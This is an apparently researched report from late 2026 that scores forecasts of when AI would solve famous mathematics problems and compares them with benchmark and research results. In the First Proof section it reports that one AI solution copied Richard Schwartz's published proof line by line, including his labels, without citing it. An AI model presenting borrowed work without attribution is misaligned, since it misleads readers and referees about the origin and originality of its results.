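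A survey puts the same questions to a selected group, whose members answer without seeing one another's replies and usually gain nothing by being right. Analysts then combine the answers. The research group AI Impacts asks each AI researcher for three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI reaching a milestone. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The year in which the average curve reaches 50% can differ from the median respondent's 50% year. If a fifth of the respondents thought AI would never reach a milestone, the average curve would reach 50% only when the others' curves averaged 62.5%.

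### Metaculus on the Millennium problems

In October 2024 Metaculus opened its question about when an AI system, "operating independently", would settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Some of the readings below have approximate dates.

| Reading | Forecasters | Median | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2024 | – | October 2039 | – |
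| Metaculus, early 2025 | 14 | December 2033 | 39.3% |
| Metaculus, around mid-2025 | 16 | July 2036 | 27.8% |
| Metaculus, around mid-2025 | 17 | December 2035 | 26.5% |
| Metaculus, later in 2025 | 18 | August 2035 | 26.8% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | 20 | June 2035 | – |

The median moved by almost six years in a few months, then partly reversed. Two newcomers could not have caused the fall from 39.3% to 27.8% if all forecasts counted equally, because even two forecasts of 0% would have left the average at 34.4%. Either some of the original 14 forecasters became more pessimistic, or the extra weight on recent forecasts let one or two people move the figure. The crowd moved in the wrong direction, since AI was getting better at mathematics during those months.

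The results of autumn 2026 don't yet meet the criteria. People guided the AI on the Riemann hypothesis and on Navier–Stokes without an outside force, so neither proof is a good example of an AI operating independently. OpenAI's September proof for Navier–Stokes with an outside force is a better candidate, if the dispute over credit doesn't rule it out, but no journal had published it by early December. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reported that OpenAI would not claim the prize, so the company has little reason to hurry. If a journal published the proof in 2028, the question would resolve about seven years before the latest median.

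Forecasters did better on a question with a much nearer deadline. In January 2025, 75 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 0.8% chance of a yes to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* by the end of that June. No AI system did, so the forecast's Brier score was almost perfect, but a forecast of 5% would have scored nearly as well. The figure was also a poor guide to later years. A constant 0.8% chance in every half-year would add up to only about 8% by the end of 2029, but AI settled Navier–Stokes 14 months after the deadline.

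The most popular of these questions had no deadline. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next problem before people did. The crowd put the probability at 40% in November 2024 and 38% a year later, with 230 forecasters. Because the question was about who would be first, these forecasts don't show how soon people expected AI to solve a problem. The September proof points to "yes" as the answer.

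Metaculus also forecast when the next solution by anyone, human or machine, would come. In November 2025 the median forecast of its 61 forecasters was September 2031, and they gave a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028. The solution came two years before the earlier of those dates.

### Manifold's markets

Manifold had two markets titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, one of which capitalized "Artificial Intelligence". Their rules were nearly the same, and both required either a journal paper or a submission accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute. The lowercase market, with 53 traders, gave 31% to the years 2025 to 2029. The capitalized market, with 46 traders, gave the same years 55%.

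If the two markets were sure to resolve the same way, a trader could have bought "yes" in the cheaper one for 0.31 and "no" in the other for 0.45, spending 0.76 for a guaranteed payout of 1. In a large market, traders would quickly have taken that profit and closed the gap. The gap suggests that prices in markets this small can be off by 20 points or more for no good reason.

A more ambitious Manifold market, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*, stood at 19% with 87 traders at some point after the summer of 2025. To meet its criteria, AI would have to match a team of Fields medallists on any problem that fits on a sheet of paper, and beat people on cost and speed. It would not need to choose good questions.

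One trader argued for "yes" because models had improved enormously in two years, could check their own work and knew every published technique. Another bet heavily on "no" because they thought four and a half years was "way too quick". The second trader also thought it would be stupid to resolve the market "yes" if an AI wrote 300 *Annals* papers by finding counterexamples. The market's creator disagreed, because the question was about solving problems, not replacing mathematicians.

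The 19% looks more sceptical than it was because of the condition in the market's title. The market is void if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives first, and the market's creator defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the work people do remotely. This excludes the scenarios in which AI improves fastest. A trader who gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030, was sure it would be superhuman at mathematics, and gave 19% in the remaining cases would have an overall forecast of 43%.

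The deadline is still three years away. AI has already proved theorems that Fields medallists could not, but nobody has checked whether it can solve everything they can. For difficult cases, the question's creator proposed asking whether a person with the AI's abilities would be the greatest mathematical problem solver of all time. By that standard, the 19% forecast now looks much too low.

Manifold's question *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*, which runs until the end of 2030, stood at 18%, with 12 traders. It compares the chance that a publicly available AI proves a typical open conjecture within a year with the chance that a mathematician does so without AI. The best system in Adamczewski and Bloom's tests solved only 3% of the open Erdős problems, but a mathematician's chance of solving a typical one in a given year is probably even lower, since most have been open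 for decades. AI may therefore be close to meeting the question's terms, although many of the best results of 2026 came from models that were not public.

In 2025 Manifold's traders also gave AI a better than even chance of writing *Annals*-quality papers by 2030. They evidently expected a long gap between that level and superhuman problem solving. The unit distance proof and OpenAI's proof on Navier–Stokes were only four months apart.

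### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts ran its surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 31 of them forecast when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". Their median forecast was 43.4 years, or late 2059. Respondents expected AI to write a bestseller after 33 years and to outperform people at every task after 45, so they saw research mathematics as one of the last tasks AI would master.

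The much larger 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew responses from 2,778 researchers, about 250 of whom considered each task. The median forecast for publishable theorems was now 22 years, or 2045. Respondents also answered a new question about when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solve one "without more input from humans". Their median forecast was 27 years, or 2050.

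Respondents also thought that machines would do every task better than human workers by 2047, three years before they could solve a long-standing problem. Both forecasts can be right, because no human worker can solve a Millennium problem on request. But the order suggests that many people saw these problems as beyond ordinary human-level ability.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, with the 2023 survey. The answers about theorems were almost identical, with a margin of roughly seven years either way, so the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys had little effect on these forecasts. Over the same period, the forecast date for machines doing every task better than people moved 13 years earlier. GPT-4 was bad at research mathematics, so it was reasonable not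 to change the theorem forecast much because of its abilities, but less reasonable to assume that its successors would improve slowly.

The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for fixed years. Although the two versions are logically equivalent, the first group's median forecast for machines that outperform people at everything was 17 years, and the second group's was 34. The combined figure was 24 years. If the effect was proportionally as large for long-standing problems, the more optimistic half would have said about 19 years instead of 27, which would still put the date at 2042.

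The AI Impacts survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, even if no one had built or published anything. OpenAI settled Navier–Stokes in September 2026, so the task was probably feasible by this definition by the end of 2025, about 25 years before the survey's median forecast.

The forecast about theorems is harder to settle. By October AI was routinely proving publishable theorems, but it rarely chose which ones to prove. The best example of an AI choosing its own question is Claude's decision to work on the percentage of zeros.

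Extrapolating the trend in the survey answers would have given a better date than the answers themselves. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected wait for publishable theorems fell from 43.4 years to 22, or about three years per year. At that rate, it would have reached zero in about 2031. This method is crude, because the 2016 figure comes from only 31 people and the answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. But forecasters who keep revising in the same direction have probably been revising too slowly, and they could have allowed for that.

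### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that makes monthly forecasts about AI. Its 339 experts come from universities, companies and policy organisations, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament.

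LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts collected in August and September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. They estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20.4% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar estimates, and the superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%.

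The experts disagreed among themselves far more than the three groups disagreed with one another. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it first, about two months after that period ended.

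One expert instead cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Other pessimists thought AI would need an entirely new architecture or "deep conceptual breakthroughs". But developers succeeded with language models trained and run in ways that already existed in 2025, and the proofs mostly combined known ideas.

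Pessimists also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate gives about a 19% chance of another solution by the end of 2030, almost the same as the median expert's 20%. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, noted that the problems were about 100 years old on average when counted from their origins. At one solution per 700 problem-years, the chance of solving any of the remaining six by then is only about 4%. Both rates describe mathematicians working without useful AI, so they are weak evidence about what AI would do.

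Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, and said Hassabis's remark had influenced his forecast most. He guessed he was more likely underestimating progress than overestimating it, because the AI DeepMind was using would not get worse.

### Whether mathematicians would have done better

None of these groups was made up of mathematicians. The panel's experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy organisations, though at least one mathematician took part. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish on AI. Epoch AI interviewed four mathematicians and olympiad experts in 2024, too few to represent the profession.

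Individual mathematicians' forecasts give little reason to think that a poll of mathematicians would have been more accurate. Terence Tao correctly predicted AI co-authors in 2026, but Daniel Litt expected that AI would not solve a Millennium problem autonomously for another ten years. Knowing how hard the problems were may have made mathematicians more cautious than AI researchers.

### The scores

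The table counts an event as having happened once AI did the mathematics, whatever journals or the Clay Institute decide later.

| Source | Forecast | Figure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 0.8% | Did not happen; Brier score below 0.0001 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | AI solves one independently | Median June 2035 | Almost nine years too late, if the September proof was independent |
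| isinlor, November 2025 | AI solves the next one | 38% | Happened; Brier score 0.38 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Anyone solves the next one | Median September 2031 | Five years too late |
| Manifold, after summer 2025 | Superhuman problem solving before 2030, if no AGI | 19% | Open |
| Manifold, undated | AI better than people at proving theorems by the end of 2030 | 18% | Open |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI routinely finds and proves publishable theorems | Median late 2059 | Open; 33 years too late if people may choose the theorems |
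| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same | Median 2045 | Open; 19 years too late if people may choose the theorems |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI solves a long-standing problem alone | Median 2050 | 24 years too late |
| LEAP, experts, 2025 | AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 | 20% | Happened; Brier score 0.64 |

### Why the crowds were late

The small number of forecasters explains why Metaculus' median jumped around and why two Manifold markets disagreed, but not why the forecasts were all too late. If the errors were due only to chance, some groups should have predicted dates that were too early, and larger groups should have been more accurate. But more than a thousand members of the public gave about the same answer as 58 superforecasters, and the AI researchers, the largest group of experts, gave the latest dates.

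Forecasts that people never updated can't be the main cause either. Every survey answer is new, the panel gave its forecasts only a year before OpenAI's proof, and Metaculus' crowd became more pessimistic during 2025 because people joined or changed their minds. However, all the dated forecasts in the table were made before the first autonomous Erdős solutions of January 2026, so they don't show how quickly these crowds reacted once AI began solving open problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does report that by April and May 2026 the panel's members had raised their estimates on a broader question, how important AI would be in 2040.

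Strict criteria account for some of the delay. A journal might take a year or two to publish a proof, so Metaculus' median for the mathematics itself would be about 2033 or 2034. The panel's rules were stricter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the Clay Institute has to accept the solution, after its usual two-year wait. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture seven years after the proof was published. The panel's question for 2030 could therefore still resolve "no", although AI did the mathematics in 2026.

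The panel's answers for 2027 suggest that many of its members overlooked these rules. To count by the end of 2027, a solution had to be published before the end of 2025, a few months after the survey. Mayland noticed this and gave 2%. The median expert gave 10%, so at least half of the experts gave a chance of 10% or more to something almost impossible under the rules. They were probably forecasting whether AI could do the mathematics, not whether a solution would qualify in time. If so, the rules don't justify their 20% for 2030. They don't justify the AI researchers' forecast either, because the researchers' question had no such rules.

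Most of the delay therefore came from misjudging how fast AI would improve. Experts and superforecasters had already underestimated AI's progress on easier tasks, including three standard tests, one of them in mathematics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A few proofs in the autumn of 2026 decided most of the Millennium forecasts at once, so the number of late forecasts is weak evidence by itself. But the AI researchers were off by more than two decades, and their forecasts would still have been far too late if AI had needed another ten years.

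## Whether contest and benchmark results foretold research results

AI was passing one mathematics test after another while most forecasters expected famous problems to remain unsolved for another decade or more. Many people who expected AI to soon produce research results took the scores as an early sign. They argued that a model that learns to reason through many steps on problems with known answers should be able to do the same on unsolved problems. Sceptics replied that tests mostly measure knowledge and speed, because a program can do well by recognising which known trick applies.

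To judge between them, one has to check how well people forecast the scores, and then how soon research followed.

### High-school problems

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, released in 2021. The best model of the time solved 6.9% of them. A computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. According to the paper that introduced MATH, if the trend with model size continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3.

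In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had helped create the MATH benchmark, reported the results of a forecasting contest with prize money. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13% in June 2022 and 52% in June 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high, but a Google model called Minerva nearly reached it three years early, scoring 50.3% at the end of June 2022.

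Minerva's largest version had 540 billion parameters. Google trained it on papers and web pages full of mathematics, had it write out its steps, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. The trend in model size did not account for these methods. The forecasters did badly, but far better than the people who extended a single trend line.

### Olympiad gold

In late 2021 two writers on AI safety, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about how smoothly AI would improve. Christiano expected mostly gradual progress, predictable from trends, while Yudkowsky expected trends to break. They looked for an event they disagreed about and settled on an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

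The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same event in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Their median dates for the first gold were 2035 and 2030, respectively.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company's model scored 35 out of 42 points and describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model.

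| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | Below 8% | At least 0.85 |
| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | Above 16% | At most 0.71 |

All four did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Brier scores also don't show well how much the forecasts differed. Yudkowsky thought the event at least twice as likely as Christiano did, and about seven times as likely as the superforecasters did. But this is one event, and even Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't happen.

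Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads at 4%. In 2025 that was the sixth problem, and neither company's model solved it, so his forecast was good, with a Brier score of 0.0016. He seems to have been roughly right about the hardest problems but wrong about how many of the others a model would solve.

A year earlier, in July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal, though they took up to three days on some problems. Epoch AI quoted Gowers as calling this well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art.

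### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because few existing tests were still hard for AI models. It consists of original problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. Models must submit a short program that returns the answer, usually a number or formula, so a computer can check it. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, thought AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Gowers said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time.

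About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%. Other models scored lower in Epoch AI's own tests well into 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing time or a different subset of problems. Tier 4 in the table is a set of exceptionally hard problems that Epoch AI added in 2025.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
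|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI's own test) | 25% | – |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | – |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – | 2% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| June 2026, corrected problems | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026, corrected problems | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

Tao's forecast of "several years" failed within 19 months, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the scores of Claude Fable 5. He hadn't said how many years he meant, but 19 months is too short on any reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, which means one wrong answer on the 41 remaining private problems.

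The 2026 jump in scores is partly an artefact of errors in the benchmark. An audit had found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model that correctly solved a faulty problem could have lost the point, so the 2025 scores were too low. Models had also solved more problems between them than any one could in a single run, with 57% solved at least once according to an October 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

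Some people suspected another flaw, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see some of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allows a rough check. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. In two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of those 28 and five of the 20 it could not have seen. The numbers are too small for the difference to mean much, but it doesn't suggest that access helped.

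FrontierMath also did not resolve the sceptics' main objection, because a model can sometimes reach the right number by guessing or through an incomplete argument, and mathematicians need a proof.

### First Proof

In February 2026 Abouzaid and ten colleagues tried to test AI's ability to do research more directly. They considered contest questions artificial, and wanted to distinguish solving a problem from finding its solution online. Each of their ten questions had come up in one organiser's research, and that organiser had proved the answer in about five pages or less but had not published it or presented it in a talk. Most were lemmas from larger papers. The organisers posted encrypted answers, gave everyone about a week to try the questions with AI, and released the answers on February 13.

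One question is about networks of points joined by links. Each point is given a number, and each link contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. A group of points is light, for some fraction ε, if the links inside the group never contribute more than ε of the total, whatever the numbers are. The question is whether every network of *n* points contains a light group of at least cεn points, where c is a fixed positive number. If every point is linked to every other, the largest light group has about εn points, so the issue is whether it can be much smaller in other networks. The question takes little background to understand, but there is no standard method to look up for answering it.

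The AI was supposed to produce a solution without any human mathematical ideas, but Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) later explained in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers had not enforced this or formally graded anything.

OpenAI tried a model that it was still training. The model solved two problems at first and at least three more over the following days as training continued. OpenAI said its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked the model to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The company first believed six of its answers were correct, then withdrew one. Google DeepMind said its system had worked without human intervention.

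Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* credits OpenAI with five apparently correct proofs and Google DeepMind with six, though experts disputed one of DeepMind's. Together the companies solved up to eight problems at least partially, or seven without the disputed one. If the total is eight, only three problems were solved by both companies, which suggests that another capable system might have solved others.

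Public models did much worse. They solved two questions in the organisers' trials, which allowed one attempt per question. During the week, amateurs and professionals solved one more using scaffolds they built around public models.

Litt said afterwards that he had expected maybe two or three clearly correct solutions from public models, and that ten would have surprised him very much. Public models produced three, as he had expected, but he had not expected the companies' private systems to do so well. Because he described his expectation after the results were in, it deserves less credit than a forecast recorded beforehand. He also noted that the successes came with "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

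### The later rounds

For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves. They allowed only systems built on public models, gave each system 24 hours to attempt all ten problems without human help, and recruited about 30 experts to referee the anonymised answers. The human proofs could be up to eight pages long. Contributors had first tried their problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the ten that were kept.

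At least one of the four systems gave an acceptable answer to seven of the ten problems, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The best was ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University in which models from several companies advise one another. It solved six or seven problems, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The counts are ranges because some answers were borderline. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 to run, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

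The second problem was almost an experiment on whether tests reward knowledge. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted and joined into a Möbius band. He set a version in which the strip consists of triangles that can stretch, so that his published theorem didn't apply directly. He wrote in advance that someone who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, that anyone else might need years, and that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. One solution followed his paper line by line in places, and even used its labels, without citing it.

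That supports the sceptics. But one system solved the fifth problem, which asks whether a randomly shaken string that gets an extra push wherever it crosses zero can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The system took a new route that impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it.

The time people needed to solve a problem poorly predicted whether AI could solve it. Larry Guth spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on the fourth problem, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) may help explain this. It found that AI proofs are nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs in the earlier results they cite, and that AI and people differ more on complex statements.

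In October the organisers raised the page limit to 12 and penalised wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reported nine correct answers from ProofCouncil, this time at a cost of $1,888, and seven from GPT-6 Astra on its own, for $36. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the other three systems scored four, three and zero. The system that scored zero was built on a model that anyone can download.

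| | February | May–June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Public models without a scaffold | 2 | 4 or 5 | 7 |
| Best single system | 5 or 6, not public | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| All systems together | Up to 8 | 7 | 10 |

The scores rose even though the proofs got longer. But each round had different problems and rules, and the February figure for public models combines results from more than one model. Williamson thought First Proof gave the most comprehensive picture for research mathematicians but hadn't run long enough to extrapolate from.

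### How soon research followed

Tests can be matched with research results only roughly, by the kind of research work they resemble. MATH problems need short, standard arguments, as routine lemmas do. Olympiad problems need a complete proof and some ingenuity, as the easier Erdős questions do. FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems take specialists days, and First Proof used real pieces of papers, so both resemble a contribution to a paper.

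| Test result | Research result of similar weight | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 scores about 95% on a sample of MATH, September 2024 | Steps in Ryu's proof, October 2025 | 13 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Erdős problem 728, January 4, 2026 | 5½ months |
| First Proof, first round, February 2026 | Preprint by Vakil and colleagues, January 12, 2026 | Research came a month earlier |
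| 88% on Tier 4, June 2026 | The same preprint | Research came five months earlier |

The last row depends on which score counts, since Gemini 3 Pro's 19% in November 2025 came two months before the preprint. The pattern is still fairly clear. Research results came about a year after results on the easiest test and about half a year after results on the next, but by early 2026 they no longer lagged behind. Companies could try a new model on open problems immediately, while test organisers had to collect unpublished proofs and find referees.

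An earlier claim would have made the second gap look even shorter. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found existing papers. Anyone who expected research results within three months of the gold medal could easily have believed the claim.

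Ordinary use also grew quickly. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August, when 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

The optimists were right that research results would follow, but the sceptics were right that a test score doesn't show what share of open problems AI can solve. In October GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the First Proof problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems in its release that month fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the roughly 4,000 it had tried. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Burnham, 2026) introduced a test made entirely of open problems. The best system solved 3% in the results that Adamczewski and Bloom reported.

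Nearly all the forecasts were about when AI would first do something, so a low success rate matters less for them than it might seem. A system that solves one open problem in a thousand would be expected to solve four out of 4,000. Sceptics who correctly saw that test problems were easier than research could therefore still be years out on the date if they overlooked how many problems a company can try.

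### Extrapolation against judgement

Because scores can't exceed 100%, a common way to project them is to extrapolate the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. In July 2025 Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, so its odds were 1 to 47. In November Gemini 3 Pro solved nine, for odds of 9 to 39, about 11 times higher. If the odds had kept growing at that rate for another seven months, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 94%, compared with the actual 88%.

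The close match is partly luck. Technical errors affected eight of Grok 4's 48 attempts, and if it had solved three problems, the same method would have given 67%. The test also changed in between, and someone who already knows the answer can easily pick a method that works. Even so, 67% by June 2026 is much closer to the truth than Tao's estimate of several years.

The extrapolation to 10³⁵ parameters went badly. Extrapolating Tier 4 scores worked better because they already reflected every kind of improvement, from training to scaffolds, whereas model size is only one source of improvement. Forecasts based on judgement were sometimes accurate too. Tao's 2023 forecast of an AI co-author in 2026 was correct to the year, and he didn't base it on a test.

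Using scores to predict when AI would do research requires a second assumption, about which score is enough. Someone who expected useful research once models could solve most of Tier 4 would have predicted mid-2026, which was a few months late for contributions to papers and about right for the unit distance proof in May. That prediction was more accurate than nearly all the expert forecasts. This method gave no date for solving a Millennium problem, because no score corresponded to one, but it would have shown that AI was improving too fast for a median of 2035 to be a safe guess.

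Scores were also a poor guide to which company's models would produce research results. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's models did worse at mathematics than their general ability suggested, though the gap seemed to be narrowing. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's model had set the record on Epoch AI's mathematics index. Yet Anthropic's Claude found the Jacobian counterexample in July and, with Alpöge's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

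Olympiad gold was probably the best early sign. The problems were new, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers, and it had to write full proofs for people to mark. OpenAI's model also wasn't a specialised contest program, so its skill was more likely to carry over to research. FrontierMath gave finer measurements, but it had faulty problems and didn't ask for proofs. First Proof was closer to research but started too late to give much warning. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made its cautious forecasts about the Millennium problems within about two months of the gold medals. Forecasters who waited for gold had less than six months before AI first solved an Erdős problem largely alone, while those who took notice when AI narrowly missed gold in 2024 had almost a year and a half.

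## When forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved

Nobody knew what test score an AI would need to settle a particular famous problem, so forecasters had to estimate the date of a solution from either how long the problem had gone unsolved or how fast AI was improving. The Riemann hypothesis is a fair problem for comparing these starting points because so many people had named it beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls it the one result that people had named for three decades as the obvious warning of dangerously advanced AI.

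### What its age suggests

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, so by the end of 2025 people had failed to prove it for 166 years. A rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. It assumes that the chance of a proof is the same every year, and that before looking at the record a forecaster considers every value of that chance, *p*, from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of *n* years without a proof is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of *p*. The chance of *n* such years followed by a proof in the next one averages 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance of a proof next year, given the record so far:

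1/(n + 2) = 1/168, or about 0.6%.

The same method gives a chance of k/(n + k + 1) for a proof within the next *k* years. The chance is about 6% for ten years and reaches 50% only after 167 years, in 2192. Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference.

A study of other conjectures gives nearly the same figure. In 2014 AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were posed and settled, then updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the fraction still open halves about every 117 years, which means a conjecture has a 0.59% chance of being settled each year. The calculation includes the time unsolved conjectures have been open so far, because leaving them out would make conjectures look easier than they are.

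The fixed half-life and Laplace's rule agree closely partly by coincidence. The half-life keeps a problem's chance of being solved at 0.59% a year, whereas Laplace's rule lowers it with each year that passes without a proof. In 1900, when David Hilbert put the hypothesis on his list of problems, the rule would have given 1/43, or 2.3% a year. Bergal also warns that the half-life is based on a list that includes only conjectures people remember. The half-life is too short if people remember old conjectures mainly when someone has solved them, and too long if they mostly remember the hard ones.

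Both estimates are weak because they treat 2026 as an ordinary year. In Laplace's rule, a year stands for a year's worth of attempts. If AI did as much useful work on the hypothesis during 2026 as mathematicians would do in 20 years, the chance of a proof that year would be 20/187, or about 11%. If it did 167 years' worth, the chance would be 50%. Nobody knows how many years of mathematicians' work to count for AI in 2026, but the calculation shows how to combine the problem's age, which measures how much work has failed, with the pace of AI, which determines how quickly new work is done.

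Mathematicians may also have done less failed work on the hypothesis than 166 years suggests. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reported in 2026 that very few mathematicians were working on it. Two years earlier, James Maynard and Larry Guth had made the biggest advance on the subject in decades, but Maynard considered it a workaround and had no good idea of how to get started on the hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that nothing was happening and that he didn't really expect anything to happen. The years without a proof are therefore weaker evidence that the problem was hard, but only somewhat, since mathematicians avoided it partly because they didn't see how to approach it.

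### Two remarks from 2024

In September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, an employee suggested that the company hoped to have AI solve the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, accused the employee of "misleading" the public. Marcus gave no date, so his criticism can't be given a Brier score. He was right if he meant that the models of the time were nowhere near a proof, but wrong if he meant that the ambition was unrealistic, since a different company's model produced a proof 26 months later.

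A month later, during a coffee break at a Harvard workshop on AI in mathematics, a group of participants agreed that they didn't care whether a person or a computer solved their favourite open problem, according to Scientific American. The magazine's reporter asked whether that included the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland replied that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems".

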